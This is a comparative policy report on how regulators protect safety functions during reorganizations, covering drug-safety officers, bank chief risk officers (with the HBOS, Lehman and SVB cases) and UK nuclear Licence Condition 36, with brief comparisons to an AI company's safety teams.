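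Inspectors grade a finding as critical if the failing harms patients, might endanger public health or seriously breaks the law. Major findings are less severe but could still put patients at risk. *MHRA Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report Published* shows that critical findings rose from 19 to 27 in the year to March 2015, although the agency carried out fewer inspections. Of that year's critical findings, about 29 percent concerned reference safety information (the current description of a medicine's known risks), 26 percent concerned the detection and handling of possible new risks, and 11 percent concerned failings in the company's oversight (MHRA, 2015).

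| Report | Inspections | Critical findings | Major findings | Minor or other findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHRA, 2013–14 | 56 | 19 | 192 | 172 |
| MHRA, 2014–15 | 48 | 27 | 169 | 155 |
| MHRA, 2015–16 | 35 | 11 | 94 | 111 |
| MHRA, 2019–20 | 22 | 5 | 76 | 46 |

MHRA's *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report 2016-2017* lists six critical and 150 major findings from 37 inspections. Across all five years, there was roughly one critical finding for every three inspections and more than three major findings per inspection. These companies were legally required to have a QPPV, so the post does not guarantee a sound system.

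The figures probably make the industry look worse than it is, because inspectors go first to the companies that worry them. Of the 32 inspections in 2021–22, MHRA carried out nine because of information it had received and five to check whether companies had fixed earlier critical problems. The counts are also rough, because inspectors often group several failings into one finding.

The figures also don't show how much damage mergers do. MHRA sorts findings by topic, not cause, so a leaflet that fell out of date because of an acquisition goes into the same category as one that somebody forgot to update. It would be useful to know how often companies fail an inspection in the two years after a merger, compared with similar companies that did not merge. MHRA could probably work this out from its own files.

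### The reports that Roche did not assess

In 2012 MHRA inspectors found that Roche, the Swiss drug company, had about 80,000 reports that nobody had properly assessed as possible side effects. The reports had been collected through a programme Roche sponsored in the United States to support patients taking its medicines, and some dated back to 1997. They included 15,161 reports of deaths, though many of the patients were seriously ill and the medicines may not have caused any of the deaths.

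EU law had required Roche to have a QPPV for years. Guidance from before 2012 also told companies to give the QPPV access to all sources of relevant information, according to a presentation by DIA, a professional association for people who develop medicines. But a QPPV cannot ask for a source without knowing it exists. Staff on a support programme may record a death only as the reason a patient no longer needs help, and not think to tell the safety department.

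Module I now advises companies to consider training people outside the safety department whose work could affect it, including those in sales, marketing and legal affairs. This is sensible, and perhaps more useful here than giving the QPPV a more senior title. The Roche case did not involve a reorganization, but an acquisition can easily create the same problem if it brings in a call centre or patient programme that the buyer's safety staff don't know about.

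EMA opened an infringement procedure against Roche in October 2012, the first under an EU regulation that allows fines of up to 5 percent of a company's sales in the EU. Roche went back through the reports, and in November 2013 EMA concluded that they did not change the balance of benefits and risks for the medicines concerned. The European Commission closed the case in 2017 without a fine.

The missing reports turned out to contain no sign of a new danger, but nobody could have known that before reading them. The case is strong evidence that a company can have a named officer and still fail to get information to that officer for 15 years. It also supports the use of inspections, since regulators learned of the failure through a visit, not through the officer. It is less clear whether the threat of a fine does much to deter other companies, since the five-year procedure ended without one.

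### The American system

The United States has no equivalent of the QPPV. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules require companies to have written procedures for collecting and assessing reports of side effects, and to send the agency reports of serious and unexpected side effects within 15 days. FDA inspectors check whether companies comply, but the rules let each company decide who does the work and how senior that person is.

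When a medicine changes owners in the United States, the new owner must tell the FDA in writing that it accepts the commitments the old owner made in the application for approval, so those commitments remain binding. Unlike an EU regulator, the FDA does not ask the new owner to name the person who will now be responsible for safety.

The best-known American inquiry into the standing of drug safety staff examined the regulator rather than the companies. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes, and critics accused the FDA of reacting too slowly to earlier warnings. The FDA then asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to examine its drug safety system. The institute's report, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2006), found a serious imbalance between two FDA offices. The office that approved new drugs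 also decided what to do if problems appeared later. The specialists who monitored drugs already on sale worked in the other office, which mostly gave advice that the first could reject.

The safety office also had fewer people and less prestige. Its staff often had to persuade colleagues who had approved a drug that it was more dangerous than they had thought. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in the same year that the safety office and its predecessors had gone through eight directors in ten years. The FDA's safety staff had kept their mission through repeated reorganizations but had little say over what happened to a drug.

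The Institute of Medicine recommended that the FDA put a member of its safety office on every new drug review team, and that the safety office and the office that reviews new drugs share authority over safety decisions after approval. In 2009 the FDA adopted an agreement meant to give the two offices an equal voice. The report's finding applies to companies too, because a QPPV whose advice commercial managers can set aside is in a similar position to the FDA's safety specialists before 2009. The finding does not show whether American companies monitor their medicines less well than European ones.

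### Does having a QPPV make a difference?

No published study appears to isolate the effect of having a QPPV. The EU requires every licence holder to have one, so there is no similar group of European companies without one for comparison. The EU also strengthened other parts of the system in 2012, so comparing reporting before and after that year would combine the effects of several changes.

Comparing Europe with America is not much easier. *Drug Manufacturers' Delayed Disclosure of Serious and Unexpected Adverse Events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million reports that companies sent to the FDA between 2004 and 2014. About 10 percent missed the 15-day deadline, and reports that involved a death were more likely to be late. A lower rate in Europe would not prove that requiring a QPPV reduces late reporting, because large drug companies tend to run one safety system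 worldwide, and many of the companies behind the American figures already had a QPPV in Europe.

A better test would follow the same companies over time. EMA's databases hold the name of each company's current QPPV and the submission dates of its reports. If researchers also had the dates when each QPPV started and left, they could check whether late reports become more common when the job changes hands, and whether this happens more often after an acquisition. This would show how handovers affect reporting, which is not yet known, but it would not measure the value of the post itself.

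## Do protections for bank chief risk officers work?

European drug law keeps a named person in charge of safety monitoring but does little to protect that person from dismissal. Bank regulators have tried to do both. Since the 2008 financial crisis, rules in the United States, the EU and Britain have given the chief risk officers (CROs) of large banks direct access to the board. Some also prevent a chief executive from removing the CRO without the board's approval.

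A CRO leads the staff who estimate how much a bank could lose on its loans, investments and trades. They propose limits on those risks and report when a business unit exceeds one. This often puts them at odds with their colleagues, because a loan officer's bonus may depend on this year's profit, while the loss that worries the CRO may not come for five years, if it comes at all.

Banking offers better evidence than drug safety in one respect, because banks managed risk in very different ways before the crisis and researchers could compare them. Official inquiries have also published detailed accounts of several failures.

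### The Federal Reserve's rule

The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks, under rules that include Regulation YY, which dates from 2014. The July 2026 text in eCFR's *Enhanced Prudential Standards for Bank Holding Companies* (2026) requires a holding company with average assets of at least $100 billion to appoint a chief risk officer with experience managing risk at large, complex financial firms. The officer must report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Code of Federal Regulations (2023) contains the same reporting rule for holding companies with between $50 billion and $100 billion in average assets.

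The committee must receive and review a report from the CRO at least every quarter, so a chief executive cannot easily keep bad news from the directors. The CRO must also tell the committee about new risks and about failings in how the company manages risk.

Regulation YY protects the risk committee as well as the officer. Overseeing risk must be the committee's only job, so a board cannot merge it with the audit committee. The chair cannot have worked for the company in the previous three years, or be a close relative of anyone who was an executive there during that time. At least one member must have managed risk at a large financial firm, and the committee must keep full records of its decisions.

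But these provisions do not require the committee to approve the CRO's dismissal. A chief executive can remove the CRO and tell the directors afterwards, unless the company's own policies give the directors a say. The company must ensure that the CRO's pay is consistent with an objective assessment of the company's risks, which would make a bonus based on trading profits hard to defend. However, the regulation does not specify who decides the pay or how soon the company must replace a CRO who leaves.

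The CRO's formal authority is also limited. The regulation makes the CRO responsible for overseeing the company's risk limits and monitoring whether business units comply with them. This is more than an advisory role, but it does not include a veto over individual loans or acquisitions.

### A stronger American standard

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, which hold federal charters. In 2014 it adopted guidelines, known as the heightened standards, for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They cover much of what Regulation YY leaves out. According to OCC (2023), the board or its risk committee should approve the head of risk's appointment, removal and annual pay. The head of risk should rank one level below the chief executive and have unrestricted access to the board.

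The guidelines also bar any executive of a "front line unit" from overseeing the risk managers. These units include those that earn revenue and those that provide operational support for products. A national bank would therefore breach the guidelines if it put its risk managers under its head of lending. OpenAI did roughly this when it placed its safety teams under an executive who also runs research.

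Under the guidelines, risk managers should also tell the board or its risk committee about significant cases in which they assess a risk differently from the chief executive. In most companies, an employee who brings a disagreement with the chief executive to the board takes a personal risk. Here the guidelines require it, and a chief executive who punished an employee for it would have to explain why to the directors, who must approve any dismissal. Risk managers are also supposed to maintain the staff they need, though the guidelines set no minimum.

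Together these provisions do well on most of the six tests. The function has an owner, the board controls that owner's job and pay, and information reaches the directors without passing through the business units. The function's power to stop a decision is weaker, because the guidelines rely mostly on limits and on reports to people who can act.

### The plan to exempt most banks

In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold for these standards from $50 billion to $700 billion (Federal Register, 2025). The change would cut the number of banks covered from 38 to eight. Some of those banks share a parent company, so the number of separate banking groups covered would fall from 31 to five. The OCC had first considered a threshold of $500 billion.

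The OCC criticized the "extreme prescriptiveness" of its own guidelines and argued that only the largest and most complex banks pose enough danger to justify the burden. It said that exempting smaller banks would let them design arrangements that suit them, give their directors more time for strategy and major risks, and let examiners concentrate on financial dangers instead of paperwork. The OCC would still expect exempt banks to manage risk well. It would also keep the power to apply the standards to a smaller bank that is unusually complex or risky, although it expects to use that power only in extraordinary circumstances.

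This argument has some merit, because a bank can satisfy every requirement about committees and documents and still make a bad bet on interest rates. To support its case, the OCC cited Jeremy Newell, a former regulator, who complained at a congressional hearing on the 2023 bank failures that supervisors examined processes more closely than the risks those processes were meant to control.

The proposal would nonetheless remove a protection that the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY does not replace. If the OCC adopted the proposal unchanged, 30 banks could let their chief executives dismiss the CRO without the board's approval. Regulation YY would still require many of their parent companies to have the CRO report to the risk committee, and some banks would probably keep the approval rule voluntarily. But a voluntary rule is easier to drop during a reorganization, when the CRO is most likely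 to need it.

The OCC apparently had not adopted the change by early December 2026. No final version appears in its list of bulletins through December 2 (OCC, 2026) or its list of final rules through September 1 (OCC, 2026). The agency did complete some related changes, rescinding its guidelines on how large banks should plan to recover from a crisis and, in August, joining the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation in limiting when examiners can criticize banks. According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the new standards direct examiners towards material financial risks and away from concerns about process and documentation. Examiners may now find it harder to object when a CRO has lost influence if they cannot yet point to a likely financial loss.

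In the proposal, the OCC also asked whether it should rescind the heightened standards altogether, so the protection may not be permanent even at the eight largest banks.

### European, British and international rules

Under Article 76 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive, a bank's executives cannot remove the head of risk management without prior approval from the management body in its supervisory function. The head of risk management must also be an independent senior manager with direct access to that body. In Germany, where companies have two boards, this means the supervisory board. In countries with single boards, it means the directors when they oversee management, a job that falls mainly to non-executive directors.

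The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1619* (2024) widened the protection. It defines a bank's "internal control functions" as risk management, compliance and internal audit, according to Lawplayer's copy of the text, and the amended Article 76 requires the board's approval before a bank removes the head of any of them. Without this change, a bank might have weakened the protection of the person doing an awkward task by moving the task from its risk department to its compliance department. Member states had until January 10, 2026, to put the directive into national law, and its provisions apply in stages from the following day.

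The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where bank regulators from the main financial centres agree on common standards, published *Corporate governance principles for banks* in July 2015. Under these principles, the board or its risk committee should approve the CRO's appointment, dismissal and any other change to the position. A bank that removes its CRO should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The principles are not law, and each country decides how to apply them.

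Directors who trust the chief executive may approve a CRO's dismissal after a short conversation, but a disclosure requirement may make them hesitate because they know investors will ask about it the next day. The public announcement need not include the reasons, though, and banks often describe an executive who was forced out as having left to pursue other interests. The bank's private conversation with its supervisor is probably more useful, since the supervisor can ask for documents and speak to the former CRO.

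Britain holds individuals accountable for the independence of the risk function. Under its senior managers regime, which began for banks in March 2016, regulators must approve a CRO before they start the job. A non-executive director, usually the chair of the risk committee, is personally responsible for safeguarding the risk function's independence. Regulators can fine or ban a senior manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area. Britain has also kept the EU-era ban on removing a head of risk without the board's approval.

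The British regime puts more emphasis on handovers than the others do. Each bank must keep a map of its senior managers' responsibilities, similar to the master file that European drug companies keep. It must also take reasonable steps to give a new senior manager the information needed to do the job. If a post falls vacant unexpectedly, someone without regulatory approval can cover it for up to 12 weeks. In July 2025, the regulators proposed relaxing this long-standing rule.

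| Rule | CRO's route to the board | Who must approve a removal | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve's Regulation YY | Reports to the risk committee and the chief executive | No requirement | Binding regulation |
| OCC's heightened standards | Unrestricted access | The board or its risk committee | Guidelines backed by the OCC's enforcement powers |
| EU's Article 76 | Direct access | The board in its supervisory role | Binding through national law |
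| Basel principles | Direct access | The board or its risk committee | Not binding |
| British rules | Direct access | The board | Binding regulators' rules |

All these rules protect the CRO's job better than they protect the CRO's authority and resources. A bank can halve the risk department's budget, or leave the CRO out of meetings where executives discuss large deals, without removing the CRO. European and British rules do require the risk function to have sufficient authority and resources, but a supervisor has to judge what is sufficient, whereas anyone can tell whether the board voted on a dismissal.

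### HBOS: a risk manager loses his post

Paul Moore was head of group regulatory risk at HBOS, which Halifax and Bank of Scotland formed when they merged in 2001. He mainly checked that the bank's divisions complied with financial regulation, and was not its chief risk officer. In evidence that Parliament's Treasury Committee published in February 2009, Moore said he had warned the board that HBOS was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls.

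In late 2004 the chief executive, James Crosby, told Moore that he was losing his job in a restructuring. HBOS created a more senior post, group risk director, and gave it to Jo Dawson, an executive from the sales side. Moore complained that Dawson had never worked as a risk manager. The change could have looked like an improvement on an organization chart, since risk now had a more senior representative.

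HBOS denied that it had dismissed Moore for raising concerns. It had asked the accounting firm KPMG to investigate his allegations, and KPMG found no evidence to support them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, said in 2009 that HBOS had investigated the matter properly. Moore rejected KPMG's findings and questioned the firm's independence, because it was also the bank's auditor. He had settled his legal claim against HBOS by then. Crosby, who had become the FSA's deputy chairman, also denied the allegations but resigned from the regulator the day after they became public.

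By that time HBOS had nearly collapsed, and Lloyds had taken it over with the help of public money. In its 2013 report, *'An accident waiting to happen'*, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that the bank's central risk managers had lower status than the divisions they were supposed to check, and that successive group risk directors lacked experience in risk management. In a joint review in 2015, the FSA's two successors blamed the board and senior managers for pursuing growth without enough regard for risk, and criticized the FSA's supervision.

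These inquiries support Moore's general complaint about the risk function, but they mainly examined why the bank failed, not why he lost his job. Keeping him might not have saved HBOS, because the largest losses came from lending to companies, especially in commercial property, while many of his warnings were about sales to ordinary customers.

None of today's rules existed in 2004. The British requirement for board approval would probably not have helped Moore, because it covers the head of the whole risk function and he held a narrower post. The EU's 2024 amendment would come closer to covering him, since it protects the head of compliance, but Britain had left the EU by then. Even if board approval had been required, the HBOS board might well have approved a restructuring that created a more senior risk post. The British regime would probably have helped more at the next step, by requiring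 regulators to decide whether Dawson was qualified for the new job.

### Lehman Brothers: the CRO moves sideways

Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank whose bankruptcy in September 2008 set off the worst phase of the crisis, had a well-regarded CRO, Madelyn Antoncic. From 2006 the bank's leaders pursued faster growth and put more of its own money into property and corporate loans. In late 2007 they moved Antoncic to a job dealing with governments on financial policy. Her successor, Christopher O'Meara, had been the chief financial officer, and his background was in finance rather than risk management.

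Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, reported in 2010 that the bank had raised its firm-wide risk limit three times between December 2006 and December 2007, from $2.3 billion to $4 billion. For part of 2007, it also left some of its largest exposures out of the figures it compared with the limit. Lehman had a CRO throughout this period, and much of the damage came before Antoncic moved. Her authority had declined while she still held the title, so a rule that protected only her position would have taken effect late.

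The finance and risk committee of Lehman's board met only twice in 2006 and twice in 2007. Regulation YY, which applies to bank holding companies, requires such committees to meet at least four times a year and to receive the CRO's reports directly. It would not have covered Lehman, which was an investment bank under a voluntary supervision programme run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Lehman's rivals Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley became bank holding companies within days of its collapse, so the regulation now covers similar firms.

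Even then, Regulation YY would not have stopped the chief executive from moving Antoncic. The Basel principles fit her case better, because they say that the board or its risk committee should approve any change to the CRO's position, not just a dismissal. Lehman would also have been expected to explain the move to its supervisor. This might have achieved little, since the Commission's staff already knew that Lehman was exceeding some of its limits and did not force it to cut its risks.

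### Silicon Valley Bank: eight months without a CRO

The failure of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in March 2023 is a better test of the American rules because they were in force. SVB had about $210 billion in assets and took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors. It had put much of this money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. After it announced a loss on the sale of some bonds, customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning.

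SVB's chief risk officer, Laura Izurieta, stopped doing the job in April 2022 and formally left in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, didn't start until the end of December, so nobody did the job for about eight months while interest rates were rising quickly. The board's risk committee seems to have tried to compensate by meeting 18 times in 2022, up from seven the year before.

Regulation YY required SVB's parent company to have a CRO in either size category, above or below $100 billion. But the regulation sets no deadline for filling a vacancy, so the company could treat its search for a successor as a sufficient response. A European drug company in the same position would have needed a qualified deputy to take over at once. A British bank would have had to find someone to cover the job and, after 12 weeks, get regulatory approval for that person.

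The OCC's heightened standards did not apply to SVB because it had a state charter. They would not have prevented Izurieta's departure, because the board was closely involved in it. Shareholders heard little about the change until SVB published its annual proxy statement, days before it failed. They would have learned of it sooner if SVB had followed the Basel principle on public disclosure.

SVB bought most of its long-term bonds in 2020 and 2021, while it had a CRO, so the timing doesn't support blaming the vacancy for the bank's collapse. In its April 2023 review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest rate risk since 2017. In April 2022 SVB changed the assumptions in one of its models, which made the risk look smaller without reducing it, and over the year it removed most of its hedges against rising rates. A strong CRO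 might have fought these decisions. By the middle of 2022, however, selling the bonds would have meant large losses, so a new CRO would have had few good options.

The Federal Reserve's supervisors had criticized SVB's weak risk management. The review blamed them for failing to see how serious the problems were and for not making the bank fix them quickly enough. The OCC proposes to respond to that spring's failures by having examiners spend less time on governance. One could equally conclude that supervisors should have required SVB to hire a replacement CRO by a fixed date. SVB was also far below the OCC's proposed $700 billion threshold, yet its failure was serious enough for the government to protect all its deposits, including those above the normal insurance limit.

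### Did banks with stronger CROs do better?

The best-known study in favour of strong risk officers is *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* by Ellul and Yerramilli (2013). They examined more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 and scored the strength of each one's risk management every year. The score depended on whether the company had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and among the five best paid, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. It also depended on the experience and activity of the board's risk committee.

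They then compared these scores with each company's tail risk, measured as the average return on its shares over their worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk and fewer bad loans during it, and their profits and share prices held up better. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk in the next.

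This is useful evidence that the CRO's standing may matter, because two banks with CROs could get very different scores. But the score combines several features, so it cannot show which helped. It also does not measure who could dismiss the CRO. High pay may indicate that a bank takes its CRO seriously, but it may also give the CRO more to lose by objecting.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) looked more directly at the reporting line in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*. They compared American banks' return on equity (profit as a share of the owners' money) and their share returns from July 2007 to the end of 2008. Shareholders lost less at banks whose CRO reported to the board than at banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar measures of good governance, such as the board's independence, were not associated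 with better results and were sometimes associated with worse ones.

The study covers one crisis, and such reporting lines were unusual at the time, so the comparison probably depends on a fairly small group of banks. Shareholder returns are also an imperfect measure of safety. A bank can increase them by taking risks whose losses would fall on depositors or taxpayers, although such risks were less likely to raise returns in 2008 than in a good year.

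Both studies are also hard to interpret because banks chose their own risk officers. In 2005, a bank whose directors disliked risky mortgages might have appointed a senior CRO who reported to them, while a bank whose directors wanted fast growth might have given the job to a junior manager. The cautious bank would have done better when house prices fell, but it might have done just as well without the CRO because its directors would have avoided the mortgages anyway. Researchers can adjust for a bank's size or debt, but they cannot easily measure its directors' attitude to risk.

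Ellul and Yerramilli tried to reduce this problem by following the same banks over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between them. This makes their result more convincing, but it does not account for a bank that becomes more cautious, perhaps under a new chief executive, and strengthens its risk function as part of the same change.

### Could a CRO make a bank take more risk?

In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) studied 157 large American banks from 1995 to 2010. After appointing chief risk officers, banks tended to hold more of the newer, more complex derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else).

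They proposed two explanations. Many CROs saw their job as helping the bank earn the best return for a given level of risk, so they encouraged products that appeared to offer it. And once a bank had a specialist in charge of risk, other managers may have felt less need to watch for risk themselves. Schuett reports a similar complaint about the three lines of defence.

The study also has a problem of cause and effect. A bank that plans to trade more derivatives has a good reason to hire a CRO first, so the appointment could precede the increase without causing it. Banks also use derivatives to protect themselves against losses, so larger holdings do not always mean more risk. Still, the finding is a warning for any company that responds to criticism by creating a senior safety post. If engineers conclude that safety is now someone else's job, the company could become less careful.

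### What happened when the law required a CRO?

A legal requirement avoids some of these difficulties because it forces banks to appoint a CRO whether or not their directors are cautious. The Dodd-Frank Act, the main American banking reform after the crisis, required holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion also had to appoint a CRO. In 2018, Congress raised the committee threshold to $50 billion.

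*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper by Balasubramanyan, Daniel, Haubrich and Naveen (2019), uses the original thresholds. It compares the change in risk at banks that the law forced to act with the change at banks that already complied. It also compares banks just above each threshold with banks just below it, since the two groups should be similar apart from the requirement. Neither the committee nor the CRO had a detectable effect on risk.

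This is stronger evidence on legal requirements than the earlier studies because it relies less on banks' own choices. It suggests that much of the apparent benefit of having a CRO comes from the kind of bank that wants one. A bank that appoints a CRO only because the law requires it may give the officer little influence, which would fit Ellul and Yerramilli's finding that the officer's standing matters.

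The study's result is limited evidence for three reasons. Few banks are close to the $50 billion threshold, so the study could miss a modest effect. The years after the reform were also fairly calm, and a CRO may be most valuable in preventing rare, very large losses. Finally, other new rules, such as tougher capital requirements and stress tests, were reducing risk at many large banks at the same time, which left less for a CRO to improve.

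The study also does not test protection from dismissal, because the Federal Reserve's version of the requirement does not include it. The OCC's proposal could make such a test possible. If 30 banks lost the approval rule on the same day while eight kept it, researchers could see whether the 30 began to replace their chief risk officers more often, and whether the replacements came soon after disputes over risk. Researchers would need supervisors' help to identify those disputes, since banks rarely publish them.

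## How do nuclear regulators control changes to a plant's safety organization?

Britain's nuclear rules cover the reorganization itself, whereas the banking rules mostly protect one person's job. Before changing its structure or staffing, an operator has to show that the change is safe, much as it would before modifying the plant. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can order the operator to halt the change.

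Licence Condition 36 (LC36) applies to every licensed nuclear site in Britain, and breaking it is a criminal offence. *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), prints all six parts of the condition. The operator must keep enough money and people to run the site safely, and must have arrangements to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. ONR can ask to approve those arrangements, and the operator then cannot alter them without ONR's agreement. The arrangements must grade changes by their importance to safety and require a written justification for each. The operator must halt a change if ONR tells it to, and cannot resume without ONR's consent.

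The UK's Licence Condition 36 (LC36) covers anyone whose work could affect nuclear safety, including directors and staff at a distant headquarters, whereas EU drug law protects a single post, the qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV).

### From proposal to review

An imaginary operator has two power stations, each with its own safety department of 25 people. It wants to replace both departments with a single department of 35 at headquarters.

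An operator planning a reorganization starts from its nuclear baseline, a record of every post that could affect nuclear safety and the skills each one needs. The baseline might show that only one engineer fully understands a backup cooling system. Inspectors look for evidence that the organization in the baseline is the right size, because an operator could simply list its current staff. They also check whether the people in these posts have the time and ability to do their jobs.

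Next, the operator grades the change. ONR offers examples of four categories, although operators can use their own scheme.

| Category | What could happen if the change goes wrong | Examples | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A major reduction in safety, on and off the site | Sale or merger of the operator; a change involving more than one site | Wait for ONR's formal agreement |
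| 2 | A significant reduction across much of a site | A large cut to a team with a safety role; new shift patterns | Tell ONR in writing at least 20 working days ahead, and wait for agreement if ONR decides to review the change |
| 3 | A minor reduction in one plant or department | A small cut to a team; a transfer of duties between departments | Enter the change in a register that ONR can sample |
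| 4 | Little or no effect on safety | A cut to a team with little or no safety role | Enter the change in the register |

The grade depends on what could happen if the operator planned or carried out the change badly, without taking into account any precautions it intends to take. Otherwise an operator could move a risky change into a low category by promising to train the people who remain. The imaginary merger involves two sites, so it belongs in Category 1. By the same examples, an AI company that moved its whole safety team into its research division would probably be making a Category 2 change.

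An operator could try to avoid this scrutiny by cutting 15 posts in three separate rounds of five and grading each round as minor. ONR calls this "salami slicing" and tells inspectors to search the register for small changes that belong together. Dividing a large change into stages is acceptable, and often safer, if one overall proposal covers the combined risk.

The operator then assesses what could go wrong, both during the change and in the new organization. ONR advises asking the affected staff, even though this can be sensitive, because they may be the only people who know what their jobs involve. The assessment should list the things that must happen before the change, which the industry calls enablers. In this case, one enabler would be a trained replacement for the cooling engineer.

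Somebody independent has to challenge the grade, and the most important changes may also go to the site's Nuclear Safety Committee, an advisory body that another licence condition requires. ONR distinguishes this challenge from advice, since an adviser can help to plan the change but a challenger should have had no part in it. ONR also suggests that managers should have to reply formally to a letter of safety concern from the challengers, and record their reasons if they decide to do nothing.

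In the imaginary merger, the people who normally challenge a reorganization may lose their jobs, so managers could dismiss their objections as self-interest, sometimes correctly. Reviewers from another nuclear company would be easier to believe.

ONR expects operators to tell it about planned redundancies before they begin any staff consultation that employment law requires. LC36 itself gives ONR the power to halt a change, but ONR's right to agree to Category 1 changes beforehand is a "derived" power, which the operator writes into its own arrangements with ONR's agreement. ONR acknowledges that derived powers have no formal legal basis. An operator that ignored one would still breach LC36, which requires it to carry out its arrangements as well as write them.

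After the change, the operator has to check the result. ONR prefers early signs of strain, such as overtime, unfinished training and maintenance backlogs, over accident rates, which may not rise until it is too late. BP's executives relied on injury rates before the Texas City explosion. If the possible consequences are serious, the operator may need to keep the change reversible for a while. In the imaginary case, that might mean keeping the old departments' offices and records and delaying some redundancies.

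LC36 does not normally treat replacing one person with another in the same job as an organizational change, which leaves a gap where the banking rules are strongest. ONR lists removing the head of safety from the board or executive team as a risk that operators should assess. But an operator that replaced an outspoken head of safety with a quieter one, with the same title and seat, would mainly have to show that the new person was competent.

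### Dounreay and British Energy

In May 1998 a digger cut through a power cable at Dounreay, a nuclear research site on the north coast of Scotland, and part of the site lost power for 16 hours. HSE, which then regulated nuclear safety through its Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), began an audit with the Scottish Environment Protection Agency. According to Hansard (1998), Parliament's official record, the audit's terms of reference included the effects of handing work to contractors.

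The auditors found no immediate danger, but they judged the site's management too weak to be well placed to dismantle the plant and made 143 recommendations, according to The Irish Times' *'Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*. They blamed organizational changes that had brought in more contract staff, lost experienced workers and blurred responsibility for safety, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, accepted that its culture had to change.

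In August 1998, shortly before the audit came out, HSE assured other governments in *The United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* that existing licences gave it sufficient powers to regulate staff reductions. A year later it added LC36 to every site licence.

Dounreay was probably one reason the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII) changed its mind, but its inspectors were worried about other companies too. Laurence Williams, the chief inspector, told a parliamentary committee that downsizing had put pressure on the whole industry and that the new condition would help NII control the changes. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he also said that BNFL, the state-owned fuel company, had split its Sellafield site into several businesses, and that NII had written to the company about its concerns.

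The best account of what worried NII is its 1999 audit of British Energy, which ran eight of Britain's nuclear power stations through two subsidiaries. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service (2000), an American campaign group, sent the report to US regulators to support its case against transferring a reactor's licence to a company that British Energy half owned.

British Energy's two subsidiaries had been cutting staff since privatization in 1996. NII had inspected their procedures for managing the cuts and found them generally acceptable. In 1998 British Energy proposed to combine the subsidiaries' management and technical teams. NII agreed to merging the boards and some functions that did not affect safety, but withheld its agreement to the rest until it had completed an audit.

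The inspectors and their colleagues interviewed more than 250 people. They found that the company had cut jobs because it expected less work, but much of the work remained. Contractors filled the gap, including some employees the company had recently let go. At the larger subsidiary, supervising the contractors added to the remaining staff's work. That subsidiary had never established the minimum set of skills it needed, and in several key areas it depended on a single expert.

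Managers had also weakened the procedures as they used them. An enabler that required a trained replacement before someone left could become a promise to "provide training", with no date. In some cases, managers signed the paperwork justifying a departure after the person had left.

NII told both subsidiaries to stop reducing staff until they could show that their forecasts of future work were reliable and that the cuts would not harm safety. It did not think the stations were in immediate danger. Its inspectors found that staff at every level were committed to safety and that some managers had delayed profitable work to finish safety projects. NII published its findings in January 2000, with 103 recommendations for the company, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*.

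British Energy's organization chart would have shown little sign of the problem. Both subsidiaries had lost staff and experience around their health, safety and environment divisions, but the divisions were still independent of the engineers whose work they reviewed. The written procedures did not prevent the problem, and the failures were discovered only when outsiders compared the forms with what had happened to the staff.

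NII had some influence over reorganizations before LC36 took effect, since it had already held up the merger. But LC36 was in force by the time the company was told in the published audit to stop the cuts. The condition gave the regulator an explicit power to halt a change, and made it an offence to reorganize without adequate controls.

### How often does the regulator step in?

ONR expects to use its power to halt a change only rarely. There seems to be no published count of how many proposals it has refused, delayed or altered since 1999, but individual cases give some idea of how the power works in practice.

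In 2000 British Energy wanted to replace the three daily operator shifts at its Hinkley Point B station with two 12-hour shifts. Fewer handovers could make maintenance safer, but people on long shifts get tired. According to the UK Government's second report under the nuclear safety convention, the company and the regulator, HSE, agreed on an extended trial, with rules on hours and rest and direct monitoring of fatigue.

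When Dounreay joined Magnox, the company then dismantling Britain's oldest nuclear power stations, ONR rated the site's handling of organizational change green (*Dounreay*, 2023). The following April, the site began a larger reorganization called Fit for the Future. Inspectors visited six weeks later and found that leaders understood and supported the change, while supervisors and operators were less sure about it. The inspectors decided it was too early to give a rating.

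ONR's *Dounreay* (2024) explains that the inspectors instead gave advice and recommended quarterly meetings to follow progress. They wanted later inspections to look at recruitment for key vacancies in the new structure and at its three levels of assurance, which appear to be a version of the three lines of defence. LC36 had therefore not ensured that every important post was filled on the first day, but six weeks into the change, outside inspectors with legal powers were on the site asking who would fill the vacancies. As far as the public record shows, no outsider with such powers visited OpenAI after it rearranged its safety teams in July 2026.

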